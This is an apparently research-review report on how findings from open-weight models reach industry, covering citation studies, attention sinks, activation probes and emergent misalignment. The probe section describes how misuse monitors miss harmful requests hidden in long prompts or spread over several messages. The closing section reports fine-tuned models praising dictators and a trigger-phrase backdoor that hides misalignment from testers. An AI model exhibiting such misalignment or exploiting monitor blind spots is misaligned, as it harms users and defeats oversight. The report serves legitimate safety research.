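This is good evidence about why Chinese institutions differ from others, but weaker evidence about why the use of open models has grown overall. Papers with no link to China also moved towards open weights and account for 9.2 of the 23.1 percentage points by which the open share rose between 2023 and 2026. A researcher who cared only about having the weights and always downloaded the best model available would also have moved from Llama to Qwen over these years. Even researchers who choose Qwen for its openness get only the weights. Dunivin acknowledges that the data can't show researchers' motives. Price, performance in Chinese and the need to retrain a model could all produce the same counts.

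Missing information about authors adds some uncertainty. Dunivin could establish an author's country for just 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used only Qwen. The regression therefore leaves out many of the papers most relevant to it, and the open-weight share for 2026 is 35.8% in this smaller sample, compared with 44.0% in the full one. Dunivin warns in particular against drawing conclusions from the apparent fall in the share of papers from China.

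### Citations between universities and companies

Counts of model use show what researchers work on but not who reads the results, so researchers usually turn to citations for that. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) covers 17,783 papers published at three leading language technology conferences between 2000 and 2022, and traces where the work cited in them came from. It classifies a paper as academic if all its authors worked at universities or research hospitals, industrial if all worked at companies, and joint if it had authors of both kinds.

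Until about 2012, a growing share of citations went to academic papers. The trend reversed when deep learning arrived, with its need for large datasets and computing power. The share of company citations that went to other company papers peaked in 2017, the year Google researchers introduced the transformer. The share that went to academic papers was still falling when the data ended in 2022, though it never dropped below half. By then, joint papers received around 30% of all citations.

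Computing power seems to be part of the reason. Zhao and colleagues identified 642 papers that mention specialised hardware such as graphics processors. These papers cited academic work less than other papers did, even those with similar dates, numbers of authors and reference lists.

Part of the decline may come from how the study sorts papers. If a university group that used to work alone begins to write with colleagues at Google, its papers move from the academic category to the joint one. Citations to academic work then fall, even though company researchers are reading the same people as before. Such collaboration is common. In Miller and colleagues' sample, 87% of the papers had an author at a university or similar institution, 50% had one at a company, and 35% had both. Findings can also reach a company through its own co-authors without being cited.

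A more serious limitation is that the data stop before Meta released LLaMA, so they can't show whether companies paid more attention to academic work once universities had capable open models to study.

A citation shows that the authors knew of a paper and thought it worth mentioning. They may have built on it, compared their results with it, or thought it was wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that papers that spread their citations more evenly across the three categories were slightly more similar in content to the other sector's work. But their regression explained only 5% of the variation between papers, even with the year, sector, team size and number of references included.

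A citation count alone does not distinguish papers that used a method from papers that mention it in passing. In 2022, university researchers tested FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention, on GPT-2. Their paper had more than 2,000 citations when Miller and colleagues wrote about it. By reading the other papers in their sample, Miller and colleagues found at least seven that had used the method.

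Citations also miss adoption that produces no paper, as when an engineer at a company reads about a method and builds it into a product. Monitors that read a model's activations have gone from research to a commercial product, which a count of citations between conference papers would not show. Zhao and colleagues also left out patents, which might have captured some of this adoption.

None of these counts can show whether a finding changed another system. Suppose a team discovers a fault in Llama 2. Dunivin's method would record one more paper that uses Llama, Miller and colleagues would classify it as examination, and its citations would accumulate over the following years. All three records would look the same whether later developers redesigned their models to remove the fault, knew about it and left it alone, or had models without it from the start. Telling these cases apart requires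 testing the other models for that fault and finding out what their developers did about it.

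## Attention sinks, from a fault in Llama-2 to the design of gpt-oss

In 2023, researchers from MIT, Meta, Carnegie Mellon University and Nvidia found that Llama-2 produced nonsense when the software running it dropped the first few tokens of a long text from memory. They traced the fault to a formula that most transformers share, found the same fault in three other families of open models and proposed remedies. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss with a related remedy built in.

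### How a transformer calculates attention

Each layer of a transformer contains many attention heads, which work side by side. For every token, a head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. When a new token arrives, the head multiplies its query by the key of each token so far, number by number, and adds up the products. The result is that token's score, which is high if the token matters to the new one. The head then turns the scores into shares with a formula called softmax:

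share of token i = e^(x_i) / (e^(x_1) + e^(x_2) + … + e^(x_N))

Here x_i is the score of token i, and N is the number of tokens. The exponentials make every share positive, and the division makes the shares add up to 1. The head then multiplies each token's value by its share and outputs the sum.

An attention head's shares of attention must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, it gives most of its attention to the marker that opens every text. The marker's value consists of very small numbers, so the head adds almost nothing to the calculation. A token that collects spare attention like this is called an attention sink.

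### What went wrong in Llama-2

A chatbot would be very slow if it recalculated the whole conversation for every new token, so the software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. This store grows with the conversation, and Llama-2 also does badly on texts longer than 4,096 tokens, the maximum length used in its training. An obvious way to address both problems is to keep the keys and values of only the most recent tokens.

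Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, using a 65,000-token book and the 13-billion-weight version of Llama-2. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the model's average error, −log(p), per token. A perplexity of 5 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

| What the model could draw on | Perplexity |
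|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 tokens | 5,158 |
| The first four tokens and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks in place of the first four tokens, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |
| Only recent tokens, with their keys and values recalculated at every step | 5.43 |

The line breaks show that the model needed tokens in the opening positions, but which tokens they were made little difference. The last row supports this, since the model did well there without any of the book's opening. Recalculation turns the oldest remaining token into the first token of a new, shorter text, so it can act as the sink. Keeping the first four tokens gave nearly the same perplexity as recalculation and was up to 22 times faster per token.

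Xiao and colleagues found the explanation by plotting attention shares inside Llama-2. In the bottom two layers, heads attended mostly to recent tokens, but in all the layers above, they attended heavily to the first token. In texts of 4,096 tokens, the team found that the last token often directed more than half of its attention to the first.

Suppose a head has stored four tokens with scores of 5, 0, 0 and 0. Since e^5 is about 148.4 and e^0 is 1, the denominator is 151.4. The first token gets 98% of the attention, and the others get 0.66% each. If the software drops the first token, the denominator shrinks to 3 and each remaining share rises to 33%, about fifty times what it was. The head now adds large amounts of irrelevant values where it used to add almost nothing. In Llama-2 this happens in most layers at once.

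### The same fault in other open models

Xiao and colleagues repeated the test on 400,000 tokens from a collection of books, with three more model families. They stored 4,096 tokens in total for Llama-2 and 2,048 for the others.

| Model | No initial tokens kept | One kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
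| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

All four models got worse without their initial tokens and recovered with them, but the severity varied enormously. Llama-2's predictions became useless, while Falcon's perplexity rose by about half. A team that had started with Falcon might have attributed the loss to the missing text and stopped investigating. Only Llama-2 gained much from keeping more than one token. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models learn to use several initial tokens as sinks when their training texts don't all begin with the same token.

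Their remedy, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens in the store permanently and replaces the oldest of the others as new tokens arrive. It needs no retraining. They ran it on ten models from the four families, the largest with 70 billion weights, and perplexity stayed stable over 4 million tokens. They also fed the chat versions of Llama-2 a continuous stream of school science questions. On the easier set, the largest version answered 91.4% correctly, about the same as when it received each question separately. When the store held only recent tokens, it answered 0.1% correctly.

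StreamingLLM keeps a model's output from breaking down in a long conversation, but it doesn't give the model access to the early parts of that conversation. When Xiao and colleagues tested it with a store of 2,048 tokens, the model answered 75% of questions correctly if the answer lay 1,840 tokens back, and none if it lay 2,300 tokens back.

### Training a model with its own sink

If models use ordinary tokens as sinks, a developer could supply a token for that purpose. To test this idea, Xiao and colleagues trained three small models with 160 million weights each, using the code and training recipe of Pythia, EleutherAI's fully open model family. The first was a standard model. The second had a dedicated sink token at the start of every training text, with an embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token) learned in training. The third added 1 to the denominator of softmax so that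 the shares no longer had to add up to 1, a change Evan Miller had proposed in a 2023 blog post, *Attention Is Off By One*.

When the researchers kept one initial token, perplexity was 18.49 for the standard model, 19.90 for the model with Miller's formula and 18.01 for the model with the sink token. When they kept four, all three were close to 18.0. Keeping the sink token alone therefore worked as well as keeping four ordinary tokens. But the model with the sink token was no less dependent on a sink, and its perplexity rose to 1,235 when the researchers dropped that token too.

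The standard model and the one with the sink token did about equally well on seven common tests, so the extra token doesn't seem to hurt performance. But each model was very small and trained only once, and the perplexities come from one sample of text.

### Why sinks form

Xiao and colleagues attributed attention sinks to softmax, which makes attention weights add up to 1, but they had not shown that a model without this constraint would form no sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested this.

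Gu and colleagues first measured how common sinks were, counting a head as having one if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. By this measure, 92% of heads in Llama-2-7B had sinks, as did 97% in Mistral-7B and 77% in the largest GPT-2. Even the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million weights, had them. Sinks also appeared when they fed the models random tokens, which confirms that the meaning of the first token is unimportant. When the text was one repeated token, the sinks vanished in Llama and Mistral but not in GPT-2, which encodes the position of tokens differently. Sinks occur in more models than any single account of their mechanism covers, and later work, including *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), suggests that different circuits can produce them.

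Gu and colleagues then trained small models, with about 60 million weights, and changed one feature at a time. In the standard model, sinks appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 steps into a training run of 20,000. Most design changes did not affect whether sinks appeared, but changing the attention formula did.

| Attention formula | Heads with a sink on the first token |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 18% |
| Sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1, without division by the total | 0.4% |
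| Sigmoid, with division by the total | 30% |

If Gu and colleagues had tried only the undivided sigmoid, they couldn't have told whether the sinks vanished because the division was gone or because sigmoid treats large scores differently. In the third row, the sinks returned along with the division, so the division is at least part of the cause. The result also held in a model with a billion weights, where the share fell from 45% to 2.5% and the prediction error rose only slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. Nobody could have learned this from Llama-2's weights alone, because it required training new models.

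Barbero and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, the National University of Singapore and Google DeepMind, proposed that sinks limit how much information a model mixes between tokens. Every layer does some mixing, and after many layers the tokens' internal representations can become too alike to be useful. A head that attends to a sink does little mixing. If this is why sinks exist, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have more of them, and both did. Under a stricter standard, in which the first token must receive at least 80% of a head's attention, the share of heads with sinks rose from 46% in the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 to 78% in the 405-billion-weight version. Small models trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many.

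In another experiment they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The effect spread much further when they removed the marker that opens the text. This is weaker evidence, because removing a marker that a model relies on can disrupt the model in other ways. In the small models that Barbero and colleagues had trained with a fixed opening marker, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56.

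Barbero and colleagues suggest that models may need sinks to handle long texts. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) claims to prove that sinks are necessary for certain tasks in which the right response depends on a trigger. Gu's sigmoid models probably don't contradict these claims, though they had almost no sinks and predicted text about as well as the standard ones, because a sigmoid head can give every token a low weight. Models seem to need some way for a head to do nothing, and under softmax a sink provides it.

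### From serving software to gpt-oss

Companies added the four-token remedy to their software for running models within months. The preprint appeared in September 2023. According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, an account from Xiao's laboratory, Intel added StreamingLLM to its software for running transformers in October. Hugging Face, whose Transformers library many researchers use to run open models, followed in December, and Nvidia added it to its TensorRT-LLM software in January 2024. These dates come from the inventors and show when the option became available, not how many people used it.

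OpenAI went further on 5 August 2025, because gpt-oss has its remedy in the model itself. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), one sentence describes a learned bias in the denominator of each head's softmax. Written out, the formula is:

share of token i = e^(x_i) / (e^b + e^(x_1) + … + e^(x_N))

Training sets the number b separately for each head. In the earlier example, suppose b is 5 and the software has dropped the first token. The denominator is 148.4 + 3, or 151.4, and each of the three remaining tokens gets 0.66% again. The other 98% goes to no token. If one of the three becomes relevant and its score rises to 10, its share rises to 99%, so the extra term doesn't stop the head from attending to a relevant token.

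Miller's formula is the same with b fixed at 0, since e^0 is 1. If all three tokens had scores of 0, each would get 25%. A head could still lower each share to 0.66%, but it would have to learn to give irrelevant tokens scores of about −5.

Xiao's sink token is more flexible than OpenAI's number, b. The token passes through the layers like any other and has a key, so its score can vary with each query. It also has a value, which the head adds to its output. OpenAI's b is the same for every query and adds nothing to the output, but it takes up no place in the store, so software can't drop it by accident, and the training texts need no extra token. It also adds very little to the model's size. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers with 64 heads each, so it needs 2,304 extra numbers in a model of 116.8 billion weights.

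OpenAI explains the design only briefly, saying that it lets a head pay no attention to any token. This may be useful because every other layer of gpt-oss can look back only 128 tokens, so in those layers the first token of a long text is out of reach and can't serve as a sink. MIT HAN Lab speculates that the design may also make the model easier to compress, since sinks tend to come with a few extremely large activations that make compression harder. OpenAI released gpt-oss with most of its weights compressed to about four bits each. Nobody outside the company knows whether either consideration influenced the design.

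The design redirects spare attention without reducing it. Gu and colleagues had already tried a similar approach in their small models by adding a learned key with no corresponding value. The sinks on the first token disappeared, but 73% of heads now gave more than 30% of their attention to the new key. OpenAI's description of the architecture doesn't report whether the first token has lost its role as completely in gpt-oss, and it doesn't compare the model with one trained without the term. Anyone can check the attention shares, since the weights are public.

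### Who deserves the credit

In the model card, OpenAI calls the learned term "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks" and cites Miller's post for the first and Xiao's paper for the second. OpenAI doesn't say where its engineers got the idea, so MIT HAN Lab overstates the connection when it claims that OpenAI explicitly attributes the design to StreamingLLM. Like Miller's formula, OpenAI's changes the denominator without adding a token, but its extra term is learned, as Xiao's sink token is.

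Researchers had noticed heads that do nothing before Miller and Xiao did. Barbero and colleagues trace the observation to 2019, when several researchers described it under other names. Two groups found it in BERT and called it a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction with no effect. BERT's heads did this by attending to punctuation and the marker between sentences. Four years later, Xiao and colleagues linked the behaviour to a practical fault, offered a remedy for existing models and showed evidence that a learned token works in new ones. Engineers began to care about the behaviour because the fault made chatbots fail.

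The finding is also hard to call purely academic. Xiao began the work in the summer of 2023 as an intern at Meta, which had asked him how to make a model handle longer conversations than it had seen in training. Two of his four co-authors listed an affiliation with Meta, whose model had the fault. A third was at both MIT and Nvidia, which later shipped the fix. Under the classification that Zhao and colleagues used for citations, the paper is joint rather than academic.

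The internship influenced which question Xiao asked, but other people could check his answer without one because the weights were open. Xiao and colleagues note that all the models they used are openly available, so any university group with enough graphics processors could have run the same experiments and can now repeat them. Gu and colleagues, at a company laboratory and a university in Singapore, built on the work by measuring sinks in openly released models, including Meta's Llama, and then training models of their own.

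### Why this remedy spread so easily

The case shows that a finding about open models can reach the design of a major company's model in under two years, but not how often this happens. It is well known because the finding was adopted and both the inventors and the adopter published what they did. Findings that every company ignored would have left no comparable record, and nobody has counted them.

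This remedy was unusually easy to adopt. The fault lay in a formula that many developers used, so a remedy for one model was likely to work for others. The fault was also hard to dispute, because it raised a single number from about 5 to over 5,000. The four-token version takes a few lines of code and saves companies memory and computing time on every long conversation. Few safety problems share these features. To fix a model's tendency to give harmful advice, a company may have to retrain the model and accept more refusals, and it has to decide what counts as harmful before it can measure any improvement.

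OpenAI's adoption is also visible only because it released gpt-oss. The term in the denominator could have been in its closed models for years, or in none of them, and an outsider could not tell by using ChatGPT. The model card covers only the two open models, so even in this unusually well-documented case, it is unknown whether the finding reached the products most people use.

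## Activation probes, from research method to a commercial product

Google uses activation probes in the public versions of Gemini, according to the Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts something about the text, such as whether the user wants help with a cyberattack. Outsiders can't inspect Gemini, so the evidence for its probes is Google's own account, whereas anyone can find OpenAI's remedy for attention sinks in the weights of gpt-oss.

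### How a probe works

Suppose a company wants to know when someone asks its model for help breaking into a computer. It could have a second language model check every request, but that would be expensive. It could instead use a probe. To build one, researchers collect requests labelled harmful or harmless, run the model on them and record the activations in one layer. They then train the probe to predict the labels from those activations, leaving the model unchanged.

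The simplest design is a linear probe averaged over tokens:

score = (w·x_1 + w·x_2 + … + w·x_n) / n

Here n is the number of tokens, x_j is the list of activations for token j, and w is a list of the same length that the probe learns in training. The expression w·x_j combines the two lists the way attention combines a query and a key, giving each token a score. If the average score is above a chosen threshold, the software flags the request.

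A probe adds almost no computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. If a layer produces 8,000 numbers per token, the probe needs 8,000 multiplications per token. A separate monitoring model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 8 billion, a million times as many.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the label, but a probe alone can't establish a mechanism, because the model may not use this information when it answers. A company that only wants to detect harmful requests doesn't need to know the mechanism.

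### Where the designs came from

Linear probes began as a way of studying neural networks. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained them on networks that classify images. They compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network, since a probe measures a layer without affecting it. In one network, ResNet-50, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of images. The error fell almost steadily from layer to layer, to 31% at the last layer measured.

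A probe on a language model has to combine the scores of many tokens into one verdict, and the 2025 papers that Kramár and colleagues build on differ mainly in how they do this. One design came out of research on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking activations down into interpretable parts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether these autoencoders made better probes. As a strong competitor that used every token, they built an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token and takes a weighted average. Once they added it to the comparison, the share of datasets on which the autoencoders won fell from 19.6% to 8.7%. EleutherAI's *attention probes* then extended the design to several attention heads, each with its own weighting.

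In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues looked for conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They compared six ways of combining tokens, two of which were new to probes, as far as they knew. One is an average weighted by the tokens' own scores. The other takes the highest average score within a short window that slides along the text. On their data, the sliding window did worse than a plain average or an attention probe.

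McKenzie and colleagues' best probe was about as accurate as language models with 8 to 12 billion weights used as monitors, and it needed roughly a millionth of the computation. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, it caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. The researchers therefore proposed using a probe as a first filter and passing uncertain cases to a language model.

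Anthropic was working on the same problem with its closed models. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with biological weapons. They found that a plain average of the probe's scores across tokens worked badly on long inputs where the dangerous passage was a tiny part of the text. They instead took the highest value of a running average in which the newest token counts for half.

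| Source | Design | Models studied | Where the authors worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alain and Bengio | Linear probe | Image networks, including Inception v3 and ResNet-50 | University of Montreal and its AI institute, Mila |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Attention probe | Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B (open-weight) | Lead authors at MIT |
| EleutherAI | Attention probe with several heads | Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B (open-weight) | EleutherAI |
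| McKenzie and colleagues | Highest average in a sliding window | Mainly Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | Lead authors at LASR Labs, an AI safety research programme; others at universities and two companies, NTT Research and Goodfire |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Highest value of a running average | Claude 3 Sonnet models (closed) | Published on Anthropic's research blog |

Kramár and colleagues also tested probes that contain a small neural network, a design they credit to a 2024 paper by Zou and colleagues.

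### Why the probes failed on long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes to use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Nearly all of the roughly 3,200 training examples were short, but Gemini also accepts prompts of around a million tokens, such as when a programmer pastes in a large body of code. To imitate these long prompts, the team surrounded harmful and harmless requests with code from public repositories. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

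| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest single token | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention probe with sliding windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
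| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first two probes worked tolerably well on short attacks but missed most of the long ones. Suppose one harmful token in a request scores 10 and the 100 tokens around it score zero, so the average is about 0.1. If the same token appears among 10,000 tokens that score zero, the average is about 0.001. A threshold of 0.05 would catch the first request and miss the second.

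An attention probe can give a harmful token more weight, but it calculates the weights with softmax, so every other token still gets some weight too. If the harmful token has an attention score of 5 and the rest have 0, it gets 60% of the weight among 100 other tokens but only 1.5% among 10,000, and the probe's output falls from about 6 to 0.15.

The attention probe could handle long prompts if the team trained it on them, as the table shows. But the activations for these prompts did not fit in the memory of Google's chips, and training cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

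### Taking a maximum instead of an average

In the example, the highest token score is 10 whether there are 100 zeros or 10,000, so a probe that uses the maximum doesn't overlook a harmful passage just because the text is long. Kramár and colleagues built several probes on this principle, and the probes missed almost none of the long attacks.

The drawback is that a single misjudged token can set off a false alarm, which makes false alarms more likely in long texts. Suppose one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by chance, independently of the others. A harmless request of 1,000 tokens then causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time. The version in the table flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, and another version with twice as many attention heads flagged 82%. Anthropic's running average had the same problem (13.6% in the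 table).

Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments a probe that combines an attention probe with the sliding windows from McKenzie's paper. It takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then uses the highest of these averages. With equal weights, one token scoring 10 among nine scoring 0 would give its window an average of 1, while ten consecutive tokens scoring 10 would give an average of 10. The length of the surrounding text does not affect either average.

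Google also searched for probe designs automatically with AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. The search started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. Both designs the team kept use a maximum, which the system found by itself.

Sliding windows had done worse than plain averaging on Llama, so Google would have chosen badly if it had simply adopted averaging on the basis of that comparison. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on the whole of it, which favours an average. Detecting a request hidden in a million tokens of code depends on one short passage. The two results may therefore differ because of the texts rather than the models.

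Kramár and colleagues' own tests on an open model fit this explanation. They tried their probe designs on Gemma 2 9B, using public datasets from Kantamneni's study with prompts of at most 1,024 tokens. The ordinary attention probe was among the best on those datasets, so a researcher who had tested only on them would have had no reason to expect it to miss 88% of long attacks on Gemini.

### The results and the deployment in Gemini

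Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates from all their tests into a single number to compare classifiers. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, since nearly all real requests are harmless. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro when those models were asked to classify the same prompts. The probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model.

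A weighted average can hide serious weaknesses. The ordinary attention probe had an error of only 3.5%, although it missed most of the long attacks. The selected probe missed 26% of conversations in which a harmful purpose emerged gradually over several messages, about twice as many as Flash did.

The best results came from using the probe and Flash together. The software treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is very low and as harmful if it is very high, and sends only the requests in between to Flash. Together they had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, probably because Flash corrected some of the probe's mistakes and the probe avoided some of Flash's. The margins of error are wide and overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

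Kramár and colleagues write that their findings "informed the successful deployment of misuse mitigation probes in user-facing instances of Gemini", and they thank a team at Google that added the probes to the product. This is a first-hand report of adoption, which a citation count couldn't provide, but it is brief. They do not specify which of the designs runs in Gemini, so the accuracy figures from their experiments may not describe the product.

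### Anthropic's probes

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar system for Claude. A linear probe screens every exchange, and those it flags go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier and makes the final judgement. The company estimates that this would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0. Its earlier safeguard, which used separate language models to check Claude's inputs and outputs, added 23.7% to the computing cost.

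*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the accompanying paper, reports that a probe and a small separate classifier together did better than a combination of separate classifiers that needed more compute. The errors of the probe and the small classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, so each could make up for more of the other's mistakes. Anthropic's probe uses activations from all of the model's layers, whereas Google's uses a single middle layer.

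Anthropic ran the system for a month on traffic from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it refused 0.05% of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* calls this a "shadow deployment", which usually means that a system processes real requests without affecting users' answers. The trial is good evidence that the method works on commercial traffic, but it doesn't by itself show that the probes were protecting a live product.

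### Whether open weights were necessary

The Gemini paper documents that a company adopted a method and names the method's sources. Two parts of the selected probe, the attention weighting and the sliding windows, came from papers whose experiments used open-weight models. But Google could have developed both without those papers, since it has full access to the activations of its own models. Anthropic did its early work on probes with closed Claude models, and an Anthropic paper was the first in the table to report the trouble with long inputs.

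The sliding window is also older than McKenzie's paper. Kramár and colleagues point out that taking a maximum over short stretches of text was already well established in text classification. Using a classifier that needs little compute to screen cases for one that needs more goes back even further, at least to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images.

Some of the knowledge may have reached Google through people rather than papers. Joshua Engels co-led the study of sparse autoencoders at MIT and, a year later, was a Google DeepMind author on the Gemini paper. Neel Nanda was the senior author of the first paper and an author of the second. McKenzie and colleagues thank Arthur Conmy, who proposed the Gemini project. Google DeepMind also publishes much of its research, so its staff and academics were already reading one another's work. A finding from a group without such connections might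 have been less likely to reach a product.

Open weights probably helped by allowing more people to work on the problem. Researchers at MIT and LASR Labs could not have trained probes on Gemini, because Google doesn't give outsiders access to its activations, but they could train them on Llama and on Gemma, which Google had released. Nobody has shown whether Google would have taken longer to find the same designs without their work, or how much longer.

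Google could reuse a probe design from Llama in Gemini, but it had to train the probes from scratch on Gemini's activations. A trained probe's weights, w, fit the activations of one layer in one model, and the same positions in another model's layer represent different things. Outside researchers can test the same designs on any open model that accepts long prompts, but they can't measure how many attacks Gemini's probe misses unless Google gives them access to it.

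## Fine-tuning experiments on emergent misalignment in closed and open models

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that they had used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o, a closed model, to write insecure code. The resulting model also praised dictators and recommended crimes when they asked it about unrelated subjects. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment, and it became one of the most discussed safety problems of the year. A model is misaligned if it behaves in ways its developer tried to prevent, in this case by expressing malice or encouraging harm.

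### The discovery in GPT-4o

The team adapted an existing dataset into 6,000 examples, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). Each example paired an ordinary request, such as one for a function that copies a file, with code that contained a security flaw, and did not mention the flaw. After training, the researchers prompted the model to rate the security of its own code from 1 to 100, and it output 15. They then prompted it to rate its own alignment, and its output of 40 persuaded them to look further.

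Evans told the news site The Decoder that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to neutral, open-ended questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. But the 20% comes from eight questions that the team picked because they produced interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

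Betley and colleagues varied the training data to find the cause. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect. It also largely disappeared when the training examples contained the same insecure code but the user asked for it for a security course. The code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the apparent intention behind it seemed to matter. Models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment. In another version, described in The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the code was insecure only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers only when a question contained that phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

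The team could run these experiments without access to GPT-4o's weights because they controlled the fine-tuning data and could compare copies of one model that differed only in that data. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they also fine-tuned several open models, and the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model for programming.

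### How often the effect recurs in open models

Schreiber and Goldstein, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with between 4 and 671 billion weights. They trained each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, with different random seeds. The models then completed 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein subtracted the insecure copy's average from the secure copy's, because any fine-tuning can make a model slightly less aligned.

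| Model | Weights | Gap, first run | Gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, base model | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B, base model | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |

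GPT-4o's gap on the same test was 2.38. Only two of the 12 open models had a statistically significant gap in both runs, and both have more than 200 billion weights. Qwen3-235B's gap of 1.02 was significant, while the DeepSeek base model's larger gap of 1.34 was not. Larger models tended to have larger gaps, although this pattern is based on few large models and an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models were among the seven that did not show the effect, so an open model from the same company would have been a poor guide to GPT-4o's behavior.

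The training data also makes a large difference. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned on the same test. They caution that this is partly because the test questions are about harm and safety, which is close to what the models learned from the medical data.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two open Qwen models, with 235 and 397 billion weights, after the same insecure-code training. The comparison between closed and open models is not exact, because the training adjusted all the weights of the GPT models but only a small set of added weights in the Qwen models.

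Access to the models affected which remedies Schreiber and Goldstein could test. With the open models, they saved checkpoints during training and found that DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before it became misaligned. Someone fine-tuning that model could stop there. OpenAI's service did not provide such checkpoints, so for GPT-4o they reduced the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, to 3% of its default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the model's performance on the coding task, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o also learns the task before becoming misaligned.

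### Smaller models with a cleaner effect

Training on insecure code is an awkward way to study emergent misalignment, because the model may then answer a philosophy question with code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues set out to produce the effect in small open models that still gave coherent answers. They fine-tuned the models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports.

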